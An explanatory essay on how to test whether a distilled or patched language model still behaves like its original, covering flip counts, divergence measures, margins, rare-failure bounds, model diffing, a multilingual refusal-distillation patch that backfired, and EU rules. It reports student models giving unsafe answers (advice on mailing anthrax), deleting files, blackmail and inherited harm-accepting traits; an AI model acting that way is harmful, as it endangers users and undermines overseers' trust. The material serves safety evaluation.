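Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions before and after a patch:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 740 | 60 |
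| Wrong before | 60 | 140 |

The model gets 800 questions right both times, so its accuracy is unchanged at 80%. But 120 results, or 12%, have flipped.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found this pattern in compressed models, which store their weights with fewer bits. Under six compression schemes, accuracy stayed within about two points of the original's on seven tests, yet up to 13.6% of answers flipped. The gains and losses nearly cancelled, even though a random disturbance ought to spoil more right answers than it repairs. This happens because models tend to be less sure of their wrong answers, so these change more easily. In one 70-billion-weight Llama model, compression to four bits changed 5% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

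The compressed models with many flips also did worse in open-ended conversation, which their accuracy did not predict. Dutta and colleagues conclude that developers should judge a copy by how much it differs from the original as well as by its ability. Developers should judge a model with a safety patch in the same way.

Counting flips still misses some changes. The 140 questions that the model got wrong both times may have new wrong answers, and including those would have raised the number of flips on MMLU by 43%. For a chatbot, one wrong answer can be harmless and another dangerous. Flips can also only be counted on questions that have a right answer, which most questions of tone or tact don't.

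### What a KL figure means

A developer might report that a patched copy differs from the original by 0.01 nats per token on unrelated text. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, studied how often a difference of a given size changes the most likely next token. She made 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models and compared each copy's most likely next token with the original's after both had read the same text.

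For small disturbances, this rate grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence:

$$\text{rate of changed tokens} \approx \kappa\sqrt{\text{KL}}.$$

If every score inside the model shifts by a small amount $\epsilon$, the gap between the top two tokens shifts in proportion to $\epsilon$, while KL divergence grows with $\epsilon^2$. The share of top tokens that change is therefore roughly $\kappa\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. But $\kappa$ ranged from 0.13 to 0.565 across models and texts, so a KL divergence of 0.01 could mean that anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7% of the top tokens had changed.

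Much of this variation comes from averaging. If one copy's divergence is 0.01 at every position, its square root is 0.1 everywhere. If a second copy's divergence is 0.16 at one position in 16 and zero at the rest, the average divergence is also 0.01, but the average square root is only 0.025. The second copy would change about a quarter as many tokens. Mathematical solutions resemble the second case, with most of the divergence at a few tokens.

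Felicio recommends total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

$$\text{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |P(a) - Q(a)|.$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities that the original and the copy, respectively, give to each token. The rate of changed tokens was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. When pairs of compressed models were compared on different texts, KL divergence was lower for the model that changed more decisions in 11% of cases, and total variation was lower for that model in 1%.

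None of these copies came from distillation or safety training. Felicio's explanation assumes that disturbances push the top two tokens apart as often as together, but a safety patch pushes in a chosen direction. Even where the ratio holds on average, counting changed top tokens can miss a change in refusals. If the chance of opening with "Sorry" falls from 84% to 75%, users will get more unsafe answers, but the count won't change because "Sorry" is still the most likely opening. Total variation would be 0.09 if all the remaining probability is on "Sure".

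### Margins, and where to apply them

Since some drift is almost certain, a developer needs to decide how much is acceptable. A non-inferiority test sets a margin $\Delta$ and checks whether the data rule out a loss larger than that. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) treats "unacceptably worse" as the starting assumption, which the evidence has to overturn. Failing to find a significant difference doesn't overturn it, because a small test may miss a real one.

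In the example with 60 flips in each direction, the standard error of the change in accuracy is

$$\frac{\sqrt{60+60}}{1000} \approx 1.1 \text{ percentage points}.$$

With 95% confidence in a one-sided test, the loss is at most $1.645 \times 1.1 \approx 1.8$ points. The copy would pass with a margin of two points, even though 12% of the results changed. A margin on accuracy limits only the net loss, so a developer who cares about individual answers needs a separate margin for flips.

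Testers also have to set the margin before they know the result, as Tian and colleagues did when they tested small agents. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), an audit of claims that compressed models match their originals, uses a default margin of two points for claims with no stated margin. It does not count a margin calculated from a claim's own results as a stated margin.

A single limit on all disagreement doesn't work for a patch, because a patch is supposed to change some answers. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) proposes that developers state the scope of a change in advance and then measure any changes outside it. They would commit to the scope by publishing a hash of it, a short code that reveals any later alteration. The scope could be a rule, a description that a fixed judge model applies, or a learned score. The paper gives the example of a medical update that rewrites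 a tenth of a model's legal answers. The update will still pass accuracy tests if the new answers are right as often as the old ones. The paper reports this pattern for medical and legal updates of its two main models and for ten public fine-tuned models.

Another proposal is to test each type of prompt separately and keep the old model unless the evidence for the new one is good enough. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) works out the statistics for this, but its evidence is mainly synthetic, and no new model was certified in its small studies of handwritten digits. Strict rules can be hard to satisfy with a practical number of tests. The paper also states that its guarantee covers only one attempt. Five successive patches that are each allowed to lose two points could therefore lose ten in total.

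### Failures too rare to see

Rare behaviour is the hardest to certify. Suppose a tester sends a copy 300 independent requests and sees no unsafe answer. If the true rate of unsafe answers were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting that equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01.$$

The result is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1%. At that rate, a service with ten million such requests a day would give 100,000 unsafe answers daily. In general, $n$ trials without a failure rule out rates above roughly $3/n$. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the exact version of this calculation, the Clopper–Pearson interval. When a sample contains no failures, the interval's lower end is zero, so we can't tell from the sample whether the model is safe or fails occasionally.

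*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) considers unsafe outputs that occur once in a million samples. Ruling out that rate would take about three million trials without an unsafe output. The trials would also have to cover different prompts, since repeating one prompt reveals little about others. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves more generally that, for any limit on the number of independent trials, there is a harm rate below which observing no harm is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts are. A stricter judge that also counts borderline answers can help, because the counted events are then more frequent.

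A developer with access to the model's probabilities can detect changes on some prompts with far fewer samples. If the chance of refusing fell from 99.99% to 99%, it would take hundreds of samples to notice, but the probability of the first token may show the change in a single run. This works only if the developer already suspects a change on that prompt and the first few words determine whether the model refuses.

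### Drift after thousands of edited facts

Researchers who edit facts in language models have developed more specific tests of side effects. In *KLOD*, Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) changed 3,000 facts in an eight-billion-weight Llama model and measured KL divergence from the original on the prompts used for the edits, rephrased versions of those prompts, and unrelated prompts.

On the first two kinds, the answer is supposed to change, so a large divergence proves nothing. Jeong and colleagues therefore also leave out the new answer $a$ and rescale the other probabilities:

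$$q(v) = \frac{p(v)}{1-p(a)}, \qquad v \ne a.$$

Suppose the original model gives "Paris" 80%, "Lyon" 16% and "Rome" 4%, and an edit raises "Rome" to 88%. If "Paris" falls to 10% and "Lyon" to 2%, their ratio is still five to one and the rescaled divergence is zero. If "Lyon" instead overtakes "Paris", the edit has also changed their ratio, which raising "Rome" did not require.

The table compares an earlier fine-tuning method, LocFT-BF, with KLOD, which penalises this kind of disturbance. The figures are KL divergences at the answer position.

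| | Edited prompts | Rephrased prompts | Unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LocFT-BF, all tokens | 15.9 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| LocFT-BF, without the new answer | 9.0 | 8.1 | – |
| KLOD, all tokens | 4.9 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| KLOD, without the new answer | 0.15 | 0.58 | – |

More than 99% of the edits succeeded with both methods, so most of the drift under LocFT-BF was unnecessary. But KLOD's edits carried over to rephrased prompts less often than LocFT-BF's (47% compared with 56%).

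Jeong and colleagues also report locality, the share of predictions on unrelated prompts that stay as they were before the edits. Many of these predictions can change even when general benchmark scores barely do, so stable scores don't rule out drift. After LocFT-BF edits on a second set of 3,000 facts, the model averaged 62.10 on five general tests, compared with 62.11 for the original, but locality was only 51%. On the first set, removing one of KLOD's two penalties cut locality from 45% to 9% but changed the general average by only 0.01 points.

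*Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports another kind of damage that general tests missed. Its method stops a model from reciting a memorised passage by lowering the probability of particular words in it. The researchers then tested the edited model on other sentences in which those words were correct. With up to five small weight changes per passage, 19.3% of the predictions that OLMo, a model with seven billion weights, had previously got right became wrong. With up to 20 changes, 53.3% did. In both cases, accuracy on three general tests moved by less than 0.6 points and KL divergence on random text stayed below 0.003. The random text contained too few of the affected words to show the damage.

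A method's side effects can also vary between models. REVS, an older editing method, had little effect on OLMo's general scores, but single edits lowered a Llama-2 model's general scores by four to nine points.

### Whether side effects add up

Developers patch models repeatedly, so Hakimi and colleagues also made 100 edits in a row without restoring the weights. They did this three times, using the same edits in a different order each time. The table gives the average changes for REVS and for their method, which was limited to five weight changes per edit. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss on ordinary text, and the unedited model's was 16.6.

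| Edits so far | Rise in perplexity, their method | Rise in perplexity, REVS | Question answering, their method | Question answering, REVS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.01 | +0.2 points | 0.0 points |
| 25 | 0.93 | 0.59 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| 50 | 1.30 | 0.98 | −1.3 | −1.2 |
| 100 | 52.88 | 2.10 | −15.3 | −0.8 |

The two methods looked similar after 50 edits, but after 100 one model was badly damaged and the other was not. The order of the edits also mattered. Perplexity rose by 1.5 in one of the three runs and by 108 in another. A developer who extrapolated from the first 50 edits would not have expected this damage.

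REVS stayed stable but left more of the passages recoverable. Jeong and colleagues saw a slower decline with KLOD, where locality fell from over 85% after 3,000 edits to around 60% after 150,000. Both studies edited weights directly and did not distil the results, so they don't show whether a chain of distilled patches would accumulate damage in the same way or whether each distillation would repair some of it.

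### Searching for side effects nobody predicted

All of these tests need someone to decide in advance what to measure. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, tried to automate the discovery as well. Their procedure has three stages:

1. Group prompts by subject and collect answers to them from the original and the changed model.
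2. For each group, show a language model about 20 answers from each side and have it propose a difference. A second language model then reads the proposed difference and new answers, without knowing who wrote them, and scores how well each answer fits the original.
3. Summarise the differences that survive, and remove duplicates.

A proposed difference survives only if it helps the second model tell the two sets of answers apart. With 135 proposals and the usual 5% threshold, about seven would pass by luck even if none were real. Pope and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the $M$ p-values and accepts those up to the largest rank $i$ for which

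$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{M}\times 0.05.$$

This is meant to keep false discoveries to 5% of the accepted differences on average. The check also uses answers to different prompts than the proposal did, so a pattern found only in the first 20 answers won't pass.

The researchers first tested whether the method could find a known change. They told a Gemini model to answer as if it had one of 36 traits, such as narcissism or an interest in art, and asked it about other topics. The method identified the trait in every run, though on average only 65% of the topics revealed it. Opposition to LGBTQ rights showed up in 10% of topics, probably because the model tended not to adopt that role.

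They then examined three real changes: a Llama model distilled on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, a Llama model with ten edited facts, and a Llama-2 model trained to forget Harry Potter. The table shows how many proposed differences survived, averaged over three runs.

| Change | Statements about personality and values (135 proposals) | Openings of Wikipedia sentences (50) | Questions about misconceptions (15) |
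|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten edited facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The distilled model kept to the subject better than the original. It also described itself as an AI without goals of its own, favoured human supervision and rejected harm more consistently. The researchers suggest that DeepSeek's training on human feedback passed on these attitudes along with the reasoning. If so, most developers would welcome this side effect of distillation. But the original was a base model that had never learned to act as an assistant, so distilling from any chatbot would probably produce some of the same contrast.

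One of the ten edits concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania. The edited model brought up Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union when discussing unrelated subjects, and it was more willing to justify harm or deception. A standard yes-or-no test of the same personality traits showed an average change of only 0.015 in the probability of agreeing.

When completing sentences about people and groups, the model trained to forget Harry Potter left more blanks and made more factual mistakes than the original. None of the 135 proposed differences in personality was confirmed. Pope and colleagues take this as evidence that their method doesn't invent differences. The result is encouraging, but the two models were different, so their personalities may have differed too. Running the procedure on two sets of answers from a single model would be a cleaner control.

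The method is cheap, at about nine cents per proposal, but it finds common differences and not rare ones. Its measure of success is AUC, the chance that the judge scores a random answer from the original above a random answer from the changed model, where 0.5 is guessing. With $N$ judgements, a proposal needs an AUC of about

$$0.5 + \frac{z}{\sqrt{3N}}$$

to pass, where $z$ is about 3.4 for the first discovery among 135. For the 400 judgements used in the Harry Potter case, that is 0.6. A side effect that appears in one answer in 100 and is unmistakable when it does would give an AUC of only 0.505. By the same formula, detecting it would take about 150,000 judgements.

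The number of differences found also depends on the judge. When Pope and colleagues replaced their Qwen judge with a Gemini model, the average number of surviving differences for the ten edits fell from 29 to 14. The answers were also at most 112 tokens long, too short to reveal the damage to long mathematical reasoning that training on another model's answers can cause.

### Comparing the models' internals

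A change that rarely shows in a model's answers might still be visible in its activations. Methods that look for changes there are called *model diffing*. One of the simplest feeds the same ordinary text to both models and averages the difference between their activations over the first few tokens. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that this average can reveal what a narrowly fine-tuned model was trained on, even though the text is unrelated to that training. *Diff Mining* (2026) instead compares the models' output scores, collecting the tokens whose scores change most, and can also use unrelated text.

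A crosscoder learns one dictionary of features for both models, which lets researchers find features that are strong in one and weak in the other. Earlier versions worked poorly on narrow changes. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) gave more weight to directions that differ between the models. They tested this method on ten altered models, including cases of false facts, misalignment and subliminal learning, the last of which is especially relevant to distilled copies. They found directions that caused the new behaviour and could use them to reduce it.

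These methods can produce false positives. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that a feature can seem to belong to one model only because of how the dictionary was trained. In a toy example with known features, a spurious difference between the two models' features appeared with a small dictionary and disappeared with a larger one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that it can be hard to tell whether fine-tuning created a feature or the new data merely revealed one that was already there. One remedy is to change the data and the model in separate steps and see which step alters the feature.

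It is also unclear how much examining the models' internals adds. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that a language model reading the two models' answers did about as well as a method based on internal features, and tended to describe broader differences. Published success rates are little help in choosing a method because they can measure different things. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that one method is scored on how many suspicious inputs it catches, and another on its written description of the whole change.

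For a safety patch, the largest internal difference should be the intended change. Detecting it shows only that the patch exists, and a side effect may be much smaller. Subtracting the original's activations from the student's also makes sense only if the student started from the original's weights. If it started from random weights, its features will be arranged differently, so the subtraction would show differences everywhere.

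### Tests that would change minds

The case that distillation gives a clean copy would be strongest if a full-sized chatbot passed a comparison like Dolgova and Stich's. This test would compare the copy with a retrained model on prompts sorted by how close they are to the removed subject, and attack both models with further training. If the copy differed from the retrained model no more than two retrained models differ from each other, even on the closest prompts, sceptics would have few objections left. Large damage on those prompts would refute the claim, whatever the average results.

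People who stress the fidelity gap would want evidence about rare behaviour, since a low average gap can hide its loss. A tester could choose several rare refusals before training and write 3,000 prompts for each. If the copy lost none of the refusals in a set of 3,000, the tester could put the loss rate for prompts of that kind at about 0.1% or less. This would not show whether the copy had lost refusals nobody listed, but repeated success on lists drawn up by outsiders would make a general problem less plausible.

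The best test for inherited traits is a blind one. One team gives some teachers a hidden trait, leaves others unchanged and distils them all. A second team examines the students and reports which ones inherited a trait and what it is. The share of planted traits that the second team finds would show how far to trust a test that finds nothing, and its reports on the students of unchanged teachers would show the rate of false alarms. The traits should include faint ones and ones that the teacher conceals, because these are likely to be much harder to spot than Pope's prompted personalities were.

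Those who trust careful training could support their view by setting margins in advance for both flips and accuracy, then showing that several training runs all stay within them on every type of prompt. They would also need a control student, distilled from the unedited original with the same settings. Without it, nobody can tell whether the edit or the distillation caused a result outside the margins.

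## Whether a distilled safety patch must be tested as a new model

Testing takes time, and a safety patch is usually urgent. A developer who makes one by distillation must decide how many of the original model's test results still hold for the copy. Some would say nearly all do, because the patch is small, while others would say that the copy is a new model and that the developer must repeat the tests before releasing it.

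### The case for relying on earlier tests

People are already using the original model, with its fault, so every day of testing has a cost. Suppose the original gives $h$ dangerous answers a day and a patch would prevent 90% of them, but there is a 20% chance that the patch backfires and quadruples the rate. If full testing takes 28 days and would catch a backfire, releasing the patch at once prevents an expected

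$$0.8 \times 0.9 \times 28h \approx 20h$$

dangerous answers in the meantime. If users' reports expose a backfire after seven days, the expected cost is

$$0.2 \times 3 \times 7h = 4.2h.$$

On these numbers, the developer should release the patch immediately. Waiting is better only if a backfire would go unnoticed for more than about 34 days. The argument is much weaker for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies.

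Full testing is also expensive. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for developers of the most advanced models, gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for evaluating most risks. A developer who patched a model every week and tested each patch for 20 days would need four or five evaluation teams working all year for each risk, and the code lists four risks that every signatory must consider. To avoid that expense, a company might release its fixes in batches or not make them.

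Some of the original model's test results are also likely to hold for the copy. Adding skills to a model is much harder than removing them, according to *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. If thorough tests found that the original could not help anyone build a weapon, a copy probably can't either, as long as its teacher was no more capable than the original. Results about what a model is willing to do are less safe to reuse, because a little training can change that willingness.

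### The case for starting again

The main argument for testing a patched copy as a new model is that nobody can tell from the size of a patch how much behaviour it will change. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique for working out in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that anyone will develop one soon. With such a technique, a developer could test only for changes within that limit.

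Even if a training recipe has worked once, there is little assurance that it will work again. Dang's team trained three students in the same way, and one chose a destructive action first almost seven times as often as another. A developer who retrains the copy therefore can't assume that earlier test results still apply.

People who would skip the tests also assume that the patch is what its developer thinks it is, but a patch meant to make a model safer can make it less safe.

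### A patch that backfired

Many open models refuse a harmful request in English but answer it in another language. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this by distilling refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini, which resisted such requests well. They gave o1-mini about 28,000 safety-related prompts in ten languages and used LoRA to train three smaller models on its answers.

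They then tested the students on 3,150 harmful prompts from a separate collection, also in ten languages. GPT-4o judged each answer as safe, unsafe or invalid (irrelevant or nonsensical). The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the prompts. The table shows the students' rates. Where the researchers trained students on all of the teacher's answers, it gives the range over four or five training runs. The last column shows results from a later attempt to reduce the damage.

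| Student | Unsafe answers before | After training on all answers | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 11.7–13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 18.8–21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.2–8.9% | 4.0% |

The Gemma student became about four times as likely to give an unsafe answer, and Qwen's rate of unsafe answers rose slightly but consistently. Zhang and colleagues report that all three students became less safe, based on one run of each. In the other three Llama runs, however, the rate of unsafe answers fell slightly. Llama's share of safe answers also fell in those runs, from 77% to between 71% and 72%, because it gave more invalid answers.

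The damage to Gemma also occurred without LoRA, when training all the weights raised its rate of unsafe answers to 19.8%. Two larger models were also affected. In single runs, unsafe answers rose from 3.2% to 11.6% in a 13-billion-weight Llama-2 model and from 4.8% to 11.6% in a 12-billion-weight Gemma 3 model. A 14-billion-weight Qwen model hardly changed.

In one example of how badly the distillation could fail, o1-mini refused to answer when asked in Korean whether to wear gloves while putting anthrax in an envelope, but the Llama student recommended gloves.

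Qwen's unsafe answers may have increased partly because training made its answers in some languages more coherent. Before training, 87% of its Swahili answers were invalid, and an answer that makes no sense can't count as unsafe. In Swahili and Javanese, the share of unsafe answers rose after training by about as much as the share of invalid ones fell. This can't explain the result for Gemma, whose share of unsafe answers in Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese rose from 2.9% to 16.9%.

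All three students also got worse at arithmetic word problems, losing between 4.6 and 7.8 percentage points.

### Why the refusals did not transfer

Zhang and colleagues suggest that three causes worked together. One is that o1-mini often discussed a question instead of simply refusing to answer. Asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, it discussed motorways and unemployment, then explained why they can't be separated from his crimes. A small student may learn from such answers to discuss the subject, but not to do so with the teacher's care. A language model classified 33.1% of o1-mini's answers as this "boundary" type, 57.2% as simple refusals and 9.7% as neither.

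The researchers then trained new students only on the simple refusals. Unsafe answers fell below their starting level in Llama and Qwen. They still rose in Gemma, but by less than half as much as before. Deleting examples helped all three students here, although it had done little to prevent blackmail or date confusion in other experiments.

It is less certain that the boundary answers caused the damage. Training only on simple refusals also removed the answers that were neither boundary answers nor simple refusals, which could include some where o1-mini had complied with a harmful request, and it cut the training data by more than two-fifths. Zhang and colleagues did not train a control student on an equally small random sample, so any of these changes could have contributed to the improvement.

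They call catastrophic forgetting the most important cause, arguing that narrow training erased some of what the students knew. This fits the arithmetic scores, which stayed low after training on simple refusals. It fits the safety results less well, because the same training made two of the students safer than before, though practice at refusing could have hidden some forgetting.

The remaining suggestion is that distillation amplified the teacher's own weaknesses. No experiment in the paper tests this directly.

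The patch also differed from a typical one in that the teacher came from another company, the students saw only its text, and the prompts were all about safety. Fu and colleagues' on-policy students, each taught by a prompted copy of itself, did become much safer. Zhang's experiment shows that a distilled patch can backfire, but not how often a more carefully made one would.

This case is also weaker evidence for complete re-testing than it first appears. The patch failed at its purpose, so a developer who tested only the intended change, in the relevant languages, would have noticed. A standard arithmetic test would have revealed the other loss. The student models that learned to delete files are better evidence for broad testing, because their scores on general exams barely changed and they deleted files only in ambiguous tasks.

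### Repairing a student after distillation

When a test finds a fault, the developer can distil again or try to repair the finished student. Distilling again may be impractical if the original training text is no longer available. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* describes a repair method that does not need that text.

The method needs pairs of a good and a bad answer to the same question. For "Where did fortune cookies originate?", the good answer is San Francisco and the bad one is China. Let $P(g)$ and $P(b)$ be the probabilities that the model gives to the good and bad answers, averaged over their tokens on a logarithmic scale. Training on a pair lowers

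$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\log P(g) - \alpha \log \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{P(g)/(1-P(g))}{P(b)/(1-P(b))}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The term on the left makes the good answer more likely. The other, with a weight $\alpha$ of 0.1, widens the gap between the good answer and the bad one.

Used alone, this loss could change anything else about the student. The researchers therefore add two penalties. If $\theta_0$ stands for the student's weights before the repair and $\theta$ for its weights afterwards, the full objective is to minimise

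$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(S_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,S_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)\big) + \beta L_{\text{pref}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2.$$

The KL term penalises changes in the student's predictions on ordinary text $x$, and the last term penalises large changes to its weights. The paper writes the KL term as a Bregman divergence, which is the same for the usual training loss. The text $x$ comes from a stand-in dataset because the original is missing.

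Instead of training for many steps, the researchers approximate the solution with a single step:

$$\theta \approx \theta_0 - \beta\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{pref}}(\theta_0).$$

The matrix $G$ measures how strongly each direction in the weights affects predictions on the stand-in text. Dividing by it shrinks the step in directions that would disturb those predictions. Suppose two weights would improve the target behaviour equally, with a gradient of −1 each, but $G$ is 9 for the first and 0 for the second. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the first weight moves by $0.1/10 = 0.01$ and the second by $0.1/1 = 0.1$. Compared with moving both by 0.1, this gives 55% of the improvement with about 1% of the disturbance.

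The researchers repaired six small students, using 10,000 stand-in examples to estimate $G$. For the GPT-2 students, these were collections of instructions, and for the Qwen students they were web text. The gains are relative changes in the log-odds of good and bad answers:

| Students | Number of weights | Gain on ethics | Gain on truthfulness | Largest rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
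| GPT-2 | 120–760 million | 5.3–8.6% | 1.6–4.8% | 1.6% |
| Qwen | 200 million–1.2 billion | 5.3–8.5% | 4.0–6.1% | 0.35% |

Changing the stand-in dataset made little difference, which is encouraging for a developer who has lost the original.

The percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on the starting point. The largest GPT-2 student improved by 8.6% on ethics and 4.8% on truthfulness, but its log-odds, where lower is better, fell by 0.30 on both, from −3.51 for ethics and 6.29 for truthfulness. If the truthfulness figure is the natural logarithm of the odds of a false answer against a true one, those odds fell from about 540 to 1 to about 400 to 1, and the repaired model would still nearly always choose the false answer.

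The evidence that nothing else changed is also limited to perplexity on one dataset for each family of student models. Perplexity is an average, so it can hide the loss of a rare refusal. The researchers did not report whether the truthfulness repair affected ethics, or whether the ethics repair affected truthfulness. They also did not compare their method with an equally small step that ignored $G$, so the small step size may have done more than the penalty to preserve the model's other behaviour.

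A repair is itself a patch, so it also raises the question of whether the model must be re-tested. So does safety training after distillation. It made Tang and Yen's student models more averse to harm but did not fully remove the influence of the harm-accepting teacher.

### What European rules require

Under the EU's AI Act, a patched copy usually does not count as a new model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. The Commission therefore treats everything a provider does to a model after its main pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and can impose fines from 2 August 2026.

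This does not exempt a patch from testing. Providers of models with "systemic risk", a class meant for the most advanced models, must continuously assess and reduce that risk. A model belongs to this class by default if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations.

These providers can use the code of practice to comply. Before a model goes on sale, a company that has signed the code carries out a full risk assessment and gives the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reason to think a later development has "materially undermined" that explanation. One example in the code is further training that materially changes the model's capabilities or propensities. If the company made the change deliberately, it must finish the assessment before releasing the changed model.

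Under the code, a developer must start the assessment again but need not repeat "parts of the model's previous systemic risk assessments that are still appropriate".

The duty to do a full assessment depends on a change that the developer may discover only by testing. A patch intended to make a model refuse more would seem to strengthen the case that its risks are acceptable, so a developer might see no reason to look further. The code partly addresses this by requiring lighter tests, which may be automatic, at set points in a model's life. Bad results can then lead to a full assessment.

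A company can also avoid some work by showing that a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It must meet three conditions for each risk:

- It does not foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference, apart from a negligible margin, on quick tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk.
- It knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

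A model that meets these conditions does not need evaluation by outside experts. That seems reasonable for a patch that removes dangerous knowledge. But a patched model that had become less cautious but no more capable would pass the quick tests, and its developer might not know about the change. The code does tell companies to leave a wide safety margin for uncertainty, which should count against a developer who never tested refusals.

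Side effects can build up when a model is patched repeatedly, so the choice of reference model matters. The code limits this risk by requiring that the reference model has been through the full assessment or was on the market before the code appeared. If a reference model later loses that status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

### When another company makes the patch

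The rules differ for a company that patches somebody else's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company takes on a provider's obligations only if its changes use more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Very few patches come close. Two passes through Zhang's examples quadrupled the share of unsafe answers, but even if each example had been 1,000 tokens long, the two passes would have amounted to 56 million tokens, less than 0.003% of the text used to pretrain Gemma-2-2B.

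Compute is a convenient measure because a company can calculate it before training, but this example shows that it can be a poor guide to behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that such measures may be useful if experiments first show how well they predict changes in behaviour for each kind of modification.

The rules for counting compute could also favour distilling into a student that starts from random weights. Suppose the original model took $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train. A student that starts from the original's weights inherits that total, but one that starts from random weights does not, because the guidelines don't require a developer to count the compute used to train a teacher. If the second student took 40% as much training as the original, its total would be $8 \times 10^{24}$, plus the compute used to generate any private training text, and it could fall below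 the threshold. It is less clear whether the Commission would treat this student as a new model, given its broad view of a model's life. The Commission can also place a model in the systemic-risk class on grounds other than training compute.

### Measuring whether a model has become a different one

Pacchiardi and colleagues considered how regulators could decide the matter by comparing behaviour. One way is to give each model a score for several broad capabilities and add up the differences. Another is to compare answers to individual questions with a measure called CAPA, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

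$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{expected}}}{1 - c_{\text{expected}}}.$$

Two unrelated models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree about 81% of the time. If a model and its patched copy agree 95% of the time, $\kappa$ is about 0.73, where 1 means perfect agreement.

The researchers favour capability scores, because these capture broad changes and depend less on which questions the testers choose. This seems the wrong choice for a safety patch, since a copy could have the same capabilities as the original and be much more likely to use them for harm. The researchers recognise this problem and suggest adding a profile of the model's propensities, but leave that for later work. They also set no threshold for how much change makes a new model, which they consider a question of policy.

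Lawyers face the same problem with fine-tuned models in general. *The regulation of fine-tuning* proposes a hybrid test for separating substantial changes from insubstantial ones. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) emphasizes having companies work out in advance which changes will bring new obligations.

### What OpenAI does in practice

OpenAI's public documents show that it tests related models separately and uses some tests mainly to look for deterioration. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a flagship model, Sol, and two cheaper ones, Terra and Luna. OpenAI treats all three as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and adapts the safeguards to each model's abilities rather than its price.

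For *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, OpenAI used its deception tests "primarily as a check for potentially concerning regressions". It would have investigated further if the results in the most important categories had become substantially worse. This resembles the lighter tests in the European code, where a bad result leads to a closer look.

Such checks cover only part of what a patch can change. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company still called the foundation of its approach in May 2026, concentrates on capabilities that could cause severe harm. A copy that had begun to refuse one harmless request in nine, like the student models of Fu and colleagues, would not pose that kind of risk. A regression check that included the languages the patch was meant for would probably have caught the failure of Zhang's Gemma student.
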